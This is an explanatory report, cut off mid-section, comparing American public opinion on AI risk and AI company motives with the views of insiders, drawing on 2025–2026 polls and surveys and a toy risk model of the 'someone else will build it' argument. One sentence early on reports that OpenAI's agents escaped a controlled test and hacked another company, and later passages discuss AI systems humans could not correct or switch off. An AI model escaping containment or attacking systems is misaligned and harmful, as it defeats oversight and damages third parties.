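# What the public believes about AI developers' motives, and how insiders and outsiders differ on AI risk

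## The two groups and how their views are measured

Researchers study public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) separately from the opinions of the people who build it, and they know far more about the first. The builders work at *frontier AI companies*, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a poll of Americans that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity,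 and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents (programs that act on their own) doing the harm.

Hubinger's figure is one man's probability estimate, while Quinnipiac's is a count of people choosing between two worries, so the two can't be directly compared. Some of the apparent disagreement between AI developers and everyone else arises because they answered different questions.

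OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and few people outside the field had reason to hold a view about it until it released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. In 2023, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, company leaders including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Daniela Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. The researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic with a public warning on 8 September, the date given in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Pollsters were surveying the public within a week, which is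 why many of the figures on this subject date from that month.

### Insiders, experts and the public

An *insider* is someone who works, or recently worked, at a frontier AI company. *AI expert* is a survey category for people who publish or present research on AI. *The public* means adults as sampled by opinion polls, usually in the United States because most of the polling is American.

Survey samples of "AI experts" can look quite different from the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, listed everyone who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 and emailed those living in the United States. Few replied to the first invitations, so Pew's researchers waited for the autumn term, hoping academics would be easier to reach, and later added a $25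 gift card. About 12 percent responded, or 1,013 people. Of these, 66 percent worked at a college or university and 21 percent at a private company; 40 percent were still students. The company group could include a data scientist at a bank as well as a Google researcher.

The AI Impacts project has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and its samples have a similar tilt. For its fourth round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues the year before. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, reports the survey team's caution that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws. If so, the under-representation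 will get worse as the companies grow more secretive. Even a panel of specialists in AI risk can include few insiders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which questions a panel of experts over several rounds. Of the participants who gave an employer, 9 (4 percent) worked at a frontier AI company and 45 percent worked at universities.

How much the mix of employers in an expert sample matters depends on the question. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of company experts, so the mix affects the overall result considerably. It seems to have very little effect on answers about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, gives a median answer of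 5 percent for both academics and industry researchers. But the industry group there is also much broader than the frontier companies, so the result doesn't show how Anthropic or OpenAI staff would have answered.

A search found no published survey that samples staff across the frontier AI companies and asks how dangerous they believe AI to be. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about machine consciousness, suggests that future studies single out the researchers who develop frontier systems. The nearest attempt is by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, which has invited staff at six companies to fill in an anonymous questionnaire. Its questions are about what stops people from raising concerns and what happens when they do, and the search found no results from it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that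 campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked the companies about whistleblowing policies, but the answers are official replies rather than responses from the workforce.

The remaining evidence is testimony from people who chose to give it. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), posted on 28 July, includes a copy of what seems to be the same letter's list of signatories, with 1,134 names, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The letter is better evidence than a handful of resignations, but nobody counted the colleagues who read it and declined to sign, so the share of readers who signed is unknown. Anthropic may have the most signatories because its staff worry more, or just because the letter circulated there first.

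Self-selection can change survey results a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what attendees at a Harvard discussion of the subject believed before it started. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparable was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with 5 percent for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper also notes differences in wording, answer format and date, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap. Still, the Harvard figure alone would give a misleading picture of what informed people think.

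### Extinction, superintelligence and the nearer harms

*Existential risk* from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. AI Impacts asks researchers about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so someone who answers 10 percent may be picturing a future in which people are alive and even comfortable but no longer decide anything important. Pollsters more often ask the public about extinction alone, or about AI destroying humanity. People in the field call a personal estimate of this kind a "p(doom)", and these estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates of 99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun.

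*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. The usual argument for existential risk depends on it, because people might be unable to correct or switch off a system that plans and persuades better than they do. Most researchers think it does not exist yet. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 5.9 percent of the 103 researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said it did. Superintelligence and existential risk are separate ideas, though, because a weaker system could help someone build a catastrophic weapon and a superintelligent one might be safe.

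Most people who worry about AI have several concerns, including lost jobs, false information, the loss of privacy, and *misuse*, meaning that someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 73 percent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33 percent a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, describes a Fox News poll in which privacy came out worst, with 63 percent of voters saying AI hurts it. Researchers are also more concerned about the nearer harms. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 percent called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said so of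 a powerful AI with badly set goals.

These categories overlap. An engineered virus is misuse and could also be an existential risk. "AI hacking secure computer systems" might mean a criminal using a chatbot or an AI agent that attacks without being told to, and the 73 percent presumably include people who were thinking of each.

### How to read the polls

A *probability sample* is one that pollsters draw at random from the population. Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel by mailing invitations to randomly selected addresses from the US Postal Service's list, which covers at least 90 percent of the population, and picking the adult in each household with the next birthday. People can't sign themselves up, but they can decline to take part. About 11 percent answered the recruitment survey, 73 percent of those whom Pew then invited joined the panel, 40 percent of the joiners were still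 active when the AI survey began, and 91 percent of the panelists sampled for that survey completed it. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 3 percent. Pew then weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on characteristics such as education, party, age and volunteering, the last presumably because people who agree to take surveys are also more likely to volunteer.

In an *opt-in sample*, respondents sign themselves up, usually on a website that rewards them for taking surveys. The polling firm YouGov recruits respondents this way. It also weights its results and often gets close to the truth, but it doesn't start with a random draw. Both opt-in and probability samples can be called "nationally representative." When SmarterArticles uses the phrase for a YouGov poll, it can only mean that the weighted sample resembles the country on the traits YouGov checked. The ABC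 News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, by contrast, used Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, a probability panel.

The *margin of error* covers only the error that comes from random sampling. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an evenly split question, it is about 98/√*n* percentage points at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults, which gives 2.7 points. Weighting makes a sample less precise, and Annenberg reports that it increased the variance by a factor of 1.68, known as the *design effect*. The margin grows by the square root of that factor, about 1.3, which gives the published 3.5 points. Pollsters also publish margins for opt-in samples, which consist of volunteers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports ±2.5 points for a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults. Such a figure rests on the assumption that weighting has made the volunteers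 behave like a random sample.

The difference between two polls has a wider margin of error than either poll alone. The Straits Times reports that the share of Americans who see AI as having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August 2026 to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, the margin on the change is close to 4 points even before accounting for weighting, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance. Expert surveys need even more care because nobody has a census of AI experts to weight them against. Pew Research Center reports a margin of 3.1 points for its experts, but in its *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, the researcher Brian Kennedy explains that the results represent only the experts who responded.

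Wording can change a result much more than any of this. Politico's September 2026 poll, conducted by the research firm Public First, let respondents choose among several levels of risk that AI will destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. A writer can therefore report 63 percent, 37 percent or 17 percent from the same respondents, depending on which levels are counted. Results vary as widely between polls. At the low end, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of registered voters called extinction from AI likely.

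| Source | When, and who answered | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Blaze, on Politico/Public First | September 2026, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| SmarterArticles, on Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025, 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
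| The Pulse of NH, on ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026, adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Jain, on The Argument's poll | May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |

The alarm of September 2026 cannot explain this order, because the YouGov figure predates it by almost a year and is in the middle, while the ABC figure came after it and is near the bottom. The polls also differ in sampling methods and populations, but wording probably explains most of the variation. "Concerned" describes a feeling, and a person can be very concerned about a house fire while thinking one improbable. "Moderate risk" combines the odds with the size of the loss. "Likely" comes closest to a claim about odds alone, and most people would take it to mean roughly better than even. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at a little over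 10 percent could therefore consistently tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely.

Conditions in a question also affect what the answers mean. Half of Americans told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A respondent may say this while expecting good safeguards. People also tend to agree with the statements in agree-or-disagree items, so one survey can give campaigners on both sides an accurate figure to quote. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 65.9 percent agreed that it will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits".

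Wording affects experts' answers too. AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the answer was 2042. The answer was 2098 when it asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. The choice of average also matters. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high estimates.

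## What the public thinks AI companies want

An *attributed motive* is the reason observers think someone has for acting, whether or not it is the real one. Most AI polls ask people what they fear or what the government should do, which gives only hints about the motives they attribute to the companies. In May 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults whether AI companies and developers were encouraging the use of AI for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight percent said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers. But 71 percent also said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent said they were trying to make tasks easier for people (CBS News, 2026).

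These figures add up to far more than 100 percent because most people said yes more than once. At least about 49 percent of respondents (78 + 71 − 100) believed that the companies want both power and medical progress. If the two beliefs were unrelated, the overlap would be about 55 percent. The published tables don't show how many people gave both answers, so the exact figure is unknown, but roughly half of Americans or more hold this mixed view. The two beliefs are compatible, and many people would likewise say that a drug company wants both to cure patients and to make money.

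CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes power and the replacement of workers as "top motives", but the pollsters didn't ask anyone to rank the motives. Seventy-eight percent of respondents think the desire for power is one of AI companies' motives, and some of them may think it matters much less than medical research.

| Companies encourage AI use to... | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
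|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 77% | 75% | 71% | 79% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 79% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 68% | 79% | 65% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 62% | 76% | 68% | 68% |

Republicans and Democrats differed more in how they ranked AI companies' motives than in which motives they thought the companies had. Republicans most often said the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, while Democrats most often said they wanted power and to replace workers. But three quarters of Republicans also thought the companies wanted power, and 70 percent of Democrats thought they wanted medical progress. A majority of every group in the published CBS News results said yes to each of the four motives.

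Adults under 30 were the least likely to say that the companies want power or want to replace workers, but they were also the least likely to credit them with scientific and medical aims. They seem less inclined to say yes, rather than kinder to the companies. White college graduates said yes more often than other white respondents to each of the four motives. The biggest difference, 11 points, was on making tasks easier, so education doesn't simply make people more cynical.

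People tend to agree with survey items, which may have inflated all four figures, so the differences between groups are probably more informative than the levels. The survey question was also about why companies encourage people to use AI, which isn't quite the same as why they build it. The list of answers left out some obvious motives, such as making money, beating China, or building a dangerous technology before someone less careful does.

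"Replace human workers" is also ambiguous, because a respondent might be describing what the companies intend or predicting what will happen. At least some respondents made this distinction. In the same poll, 65 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, so at least 13 percent thought the companies were trying to replace workers but did not expect fewer jobs overall.

### What the trust questions ask

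Someone can believe that AI companies want to cure cancer and still not trust them. The share of people who express trust ranges from 15 percent to about a third across polls, partly because pollsters ask about trusting different people to do different things.

The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 found that 3 percent of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 percent some, 29 percent not so much, and 45 percent none at all. This is the broadest of the trust questions because it doesn't specify what people would be trusting the leaders to do. The poll came out three weeks after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and news of the resignation may have reduced trust.

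In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two percent had a great deal, 6 percent quite a bit, 25 percent some, 38 percent not too much and 21 percent none. It is accurate to say either that a third of Americans have at least some confidence in the industry or that only 8 percent have more than "some".

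Pew had asked the same question in August 2024, and no answer moved by more than 2 points between the two surveys. Americans' overall confidence in companies therefore barely changed, even as the share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 to 44 percent. But Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans now lack confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier there was no meaningful difference between the parties. Since the overall figure held steady, Democrats probably lost confidence at about the rate that Republicans gained it.

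Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the latest round of a survey with Bentley University, asks more broadly whether people trust *businesses* to use AI responsibly. That includes companies that use AI, such as an insurer assessing claims, as well as developers such as OpenAI. Twenty-seven percent trusted businesses a lot or some, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still slightly above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Most of the decline came from adults aged 18 to 29, among whom trust fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

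Republicans remained the most trusting political group in Gallup's survey, but their trust also fell, from 41 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026. This drop does not necessarily contradict Pew's results, which compare 2026 with 2024, because Republicans' views of the companies may have improved after 2024 and then worsened. The surveys' questions also differ enough that their results need not change in the same direction.

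The lowest figure for trust in AI companies comes from a survey that one of them commissioned. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025, and 15 percent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. AI companies came last, but only a few points behind the governments that might regulate them. State and local government got 19 percent, and the federal government and international bodies got 20 percent each. Independent experts got 43 percent.

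Anthropic's question is more about the companies' authority than their character. Passengers may trust an airline to fly them safely and still want someone else to write the safety rules. The other 85 percent don't necessarily distrust the companies, because they include people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question. The large sample reduces the national margin of error to 0.6 points, but it doesn't remove any bias from using YouGov's opt-in panel.

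Anthropic sells AI and chose the questions, so it has an interest in the results. It is unlikely to have tilted the 15 percent in its own favour, because that figure is unflattering. But the broader finding, that people want outside oversight of AI, supports the policy proposals that Anthropic promotes on the same page, including mandatory independent testing of the most capable models. The 15 percent is still useful, and other pollsters' low figures make it believable, but it would be better if an organisation that doesn't sell AI asked the same question.

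Anthropic also looked separately at the about 6 percent of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other people did, but they also trusted every other institution more. Even so, 74 percent of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71 percent of the whole sample.

Other polls cover the companies' conduct, and the answers are about as negative as those on trust. The Straits Times reports that 73 percent of Americans in the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In a March Quinnipiac poll, described in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 76 percent said companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI. A fairly trusting person could still agree with either statement.

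The public already distrusted the AI industry's ability to regulate itself before the alarm of 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 82 percent of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. YouGov conducted the poll of 1,001 people in July 2023 for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. The result may have suited the institute, but few people of any outlook would choose executives to regulate their own industry.

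### In people's own words

Open-ended questions let people name motives that a pollster might not list. For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 American adults answered questions about AI aloud between 23 March and 3 April, and the firm transcribed and sorted the recordings. People who had views about particular companies talked mostly about the companies' ethics, their use of personal data, and whether they put profit ahead of the public good.

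A 75-year-old Democrat from New Jersey thought many of the companies "are trying to do good things", but added that "obviously profit is their bottom line, so they are self-serving". She therefore expected them to cut corners on safety. Her answer mixes motives as the CBS results do, but with money in place of power. She thought the good intentions were real but that profit came first when the two conflicted, a relationship that four yes-or-no items can't capture.

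Others were less generous. A 39-year-old musician in California objected to AI "taking people's jobs and funneling the money upward". A 41-year-old Republican in Colorado doubted that the companies had much of a plan. "Just because they can with AI doesn't mean they should", he said, "but they don't think that way." He was accusing them of thoughtlessness rather than greed, a view that none of the CBS options covered. A few respondents said that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it.

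Some people are frustrated with whoever is supposed to restrain the companies. After an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained about President Trump's opposition to regulation, telling reporters that "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). She seemed to assume that companies would do as they liked if left alone.

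These quotations show how some people reason, but not how common that reasoning is. Slingshot chose which answers to publish, and 12 of the 16 quotations on its summary page come from Democrats. YouGov also used an AI interviewer to ask Americans an open-ended question about what they want AI companies to know. It sorted the answers into 13 themes, one of which was corporate responsibility and trust, and it warns that the participants opted in and do not represent the country.

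### Whether people tell the companies apart

Many people don't have particular companies in mind when asked about "AI companies." Slingshot Strategies (2026) asked respondents whether they had strong feelings about any of six named firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the firms apart.

A more conventional poll had a similar result. In May 2026, the consultancy Veleonis and the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), 59 percent chose none of them or were unsure, and Google came first with 10 percent. The same voters were more willing to pick a company for online search, where 54 percent trusted Google most.

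The same voters did have opinions of the companies overall. On average, favourable views of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft exceeded unfavourable ones by 20 points. For Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI, unfavourable views led by between 20 and 42 points. Google trains some of the most capable AI models in the world, but voters were probably judging it by its search engine and maps, while OpenAI and Anthropic have only AI to be judged by.

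Polls differ on Anthropic's reputation. It came 15th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America, while OpenAI came 68th (Axios, 2026). But in Veleonis's polling the same month, Anthropic had a net rating of −20 or worse among voters. Perhaps people who know something about Anthropic tend to like it, while those who know only that it is an AI company do not. Neither source tests this explanation. Veleonis also advises business leaders on public opinion, which gives it some reason to emphasise that the companies have a problem.

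Some of the people Slingshot interviewed admired Anthropic for refusing, early in 2026, to lift safeguards that prevent the US government from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A 62-year-old Democrat from Ohio said the refusal made her think more highly of Anthropic than of its rivals, because she didn't want a company that would "bow down to anybody". Slingshot reports that interviewees from both parties praised the refusal. Republicans and Democrats also rated Anthropic within a point of each other in the Harris ranking, but Republicans rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, compared with 1 point higher in 2024.

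People often judge a company by whoever runs it. In Slingshot's interviews, opinions of Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, depended more on what respondents already thought of Elon Musk than on the product. The leaders are generally less popular than the companies. Voters in Veleonis's poll had a positive view of Microsoft, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a net rating of −3, the best of the eight executives in the poll. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was at −33, OpenAI's Sam Altman at −51 and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg at −66. A question about leaders, like Quinnipiac's, will therefore probably produce lower trust than a question about companies, so the 24 percent in Quinnipiac's poll isn't evidence that trust fell from Pew's 33 percent.

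Younger Americans also distrust AI leaders, but they rank them differently. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* describes a CNBC/Generation Lab survey that asked 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine industry figures to act responsibly on AI. Distrust ranged from 65 percent for Nadella to 81 percent for Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir. Slightly more respondents distrusted Amodei (75 percent) than Altman (around 70 percent), the reverse of their order among Veleonis's voters. If respondents could only say that they trusted someone or didn't, many who had never heard of Amodei may have said they didn't, in which case the 75 percent partly reflects how little known he is.

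### Outside the United States

All of these figures on motives and trust are American and may not hold elsewhere. A KPMG study of 17 countries from early 2023, which Axios cites alongside its American poll, asked about governments rather than AI companies, but it found that confidence in the institutions around AI can vary widely by country. The share of people confident in the government's ability to regulate AI was 49 percent in the United States, 47 percent in Japan and 45 percent in the United Kingdom, compared with 60 percent in Singapore, 70 percent in India and 86 percent in China.

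Across the 17 countries, 71 percent thought AI regulation was necessary, so support for it extends well beyond the United States. This does not necessarily mean that people elsewhere attribute the same motives to AI companies as Americans do. Someone in China who expects the government to restrain AI firms might also believe those firms want power but worry about it much less than Americans do, or might not see them that way at all.

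## What the people building AI say they want

When the leaders of frontier AI companies explain why they build AI, they mostly write about curing diseases and making people richer. They also write about power, mainly the danger of someone else having too much of it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has a personal reason for working on AI. He says he started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). His father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

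Amodei's timetable makes more sense given what he expects AI to become. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer as a person would. He imagines millions of these systems working together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," a phrase Quartz counted 12 times in the essay. Someone who expects only a better chatbot will naturally take the same promise for a sales pitch.

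OpenAI's 2018 charter set the goal that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should benefit everyone, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). AGI usually means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as humans. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and chief scientist, Pachocki, now list three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They want the automated researcher partly for safety, because they doubt people can make enough progress on alignment without AI's help.

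Altman and Pachocki also write that they don't want to automate everything or see power concentrated among a few companies. This contradicts the two motives that Americans most often attributed to AI companies in the CBS News poll, but a company with either motive would have reason to deny it. And a personal AGI for everyone could spread power among users while leaving much of it with whoever runs the service.

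Scientific curiosity is more prominent in accounts of how the field began. The journalist Jasmine Sun described DeepMind's early days to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Investors turned down the laboratory, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and Google later bought, because its scientists had no product and refused to commercialise their work. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund finally backed them because, as Sun puts it, he thought AGI would be "the coolest thing ever".

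### What staff say in private

Researchers have rarely interviewed AI company staff systematically about their motives. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews, but these were with AI safety specialists and covered strategy rather than their motives. Sun's work is closer to an ethnography. She has had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier companies, some of them friends and others strangers. Anonymity probably made them franker, but nobody else can check what they said, and one reporter's contacts are not a random sample.

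Researchers most often gave Sun a hopeful answer. They admitted the risks but thought that success would end disease, make goods very cheap, and free people from demeaning work. Yet when she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, most said they had no idea, because they expected many jobs to disappear within a few years. People inside the companies thus expect much of the job loss that the public fears, but they seem to think the benefits justify it, or to see it as a step towards a life in which nobody has to work.

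Some also want money because they are anxious about their economic future. Sun describes a widespread belief that once AI does most of the work, only people who own part of it will have any economic power, and everyone else will fall into a "permanent underclass". She calls the phrase an edgy joke that few people believe literally, but she has met many young workers who chose their jobs because of the idea. A friend studying AI at Berkeley told Sun that about half of her PhD cohort had decided to leave early for jobs at AI companies.

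AI developers stand to make enough money to affect anyone's judgement. Companies have offered a few researchers packages of around $100 million, according to Sun, and Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, according to *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times. But insiders don't always put money first. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

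Status and belonging are harder to assess, partly because they differ from place to place. Sun says that among Silicon Valley start-ups generally, "doomer" has become an insult, and founders gain attention by promising to replace all human labour. The word carries less stigma at the frontier companies because many staff have such fears themselves. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Worrying about extinction seems to be a normal part of office conversation, at least at Anthropic.

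Other people simply like their jobs. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, an OpenAI employee writes that "for most people in the world, their job is just a job", and that they care about pay, pleasant coworkers and their families and have no strong beliefs about where the work is leading. The employee adds that OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year, and that recruits from Google and Amazon bring those companies' cultures.

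Sun also met a few influential people who didn't care whether humans stayed in charge. One said he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things after AGI. She stresses that this view is rare, and she doesn't think it is common inside the companies.

### "Someone else will build it"

Sun told 80,000 Hours that if she thought her work might displace millions of workers and had perhaps a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, she probably wouldn't do it. Some insiders do see risks that serious and continue their work. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 percent,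 according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* (2026). One common explanation for continuing is that others would build AI anyway, so refusing wouldn't make anyone safer.

For this to justify joining the race, four things have to be true:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever your company does.
2. The danger depends on who builds it and how.
3. Your company would be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead.
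4. Your company's entry doesn't speed up the race so much that it cancels the benefit.

Altman made part of this argument in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. He wrote, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that what happens with the first superhuman AI seemed very important, and that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Amodei thinks that several groups can build powerful AI, so a careful company can change how it arrives even if no company can prevent it. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In January 2026 he called the coming period "both turbulent and inevitable", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

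Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much the argument demands. Suppose that a rival will certainly build superintelligence if your company stays out, and that the risk of catastrophe is then r_other. If your company joins, it has a chance *q* of being the decisive one, in which case the risk is r_us. Joining also adds a risk *a*, because one more competitor makes everyone hurry. The total risk after joining is

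*q* × r_us + (1 − *q*) × r_other + *a*

and this is lower than r_other only if

*q* × (r_other − r_us) > *a*.

| Illustrative case | *q* | r_other | r_us | *a* | Risk if the company stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 20% | 20.4% |
| Company is likelier to be decisive | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 20% | 18.8% |
| Company is far more careful | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 20% | 19.0% |
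| Joining barely speeds up the race | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Company is no more careful than its rival | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 20% | 22.0% |

With the starting numbers, the company makes things worse by joining, even though it is much safer than its rival. It has only a one-in-five chance of being the company that matters, so its extra care lowers the risk by 0.2 × 0.08, or 1.6 percentage points, while the faster race raises it by 2 points. Joining would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 25 percent. But fairly small changes to the numbers reverse the result, and nobody knows the real ones. Big Technology, a newsletter on the industry, calls insiders' estimates of extinction risk guesswork, and the argument depends on the difference between two such estimates, which is even less reliable.

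Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Suppose two extra years would cut the risk from 20 to 15 percent, with each year contributing equally. A company whose entry took away one of those years would add 2.5 percentage points of risk, more than in any row of the table.

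However, the inequality leaves out the main way Anthropic claims to help. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because one of them has shown that a careful company can also make money. If Anthropic's example lowered the rival's risk from 20 to 19 percent, the total in the first row would fall from 20.4 to 19.6 percent, and joining would be worthwhile. Safety research could have a similar effect if rivals used it. According to NDTV, some developers believe they can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, much as engineers can't fully test a spacecraft on the ground.

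The inequality also counts only risks. Someone who expects AI to end most disease might accept a slightly higher chance of catastrophe in return. That position is consistent, but it means accepting the risk on behalf of everyone else, and NDTV's article suggests that such a decision should be made more democratically.

#### Which "someone else"?

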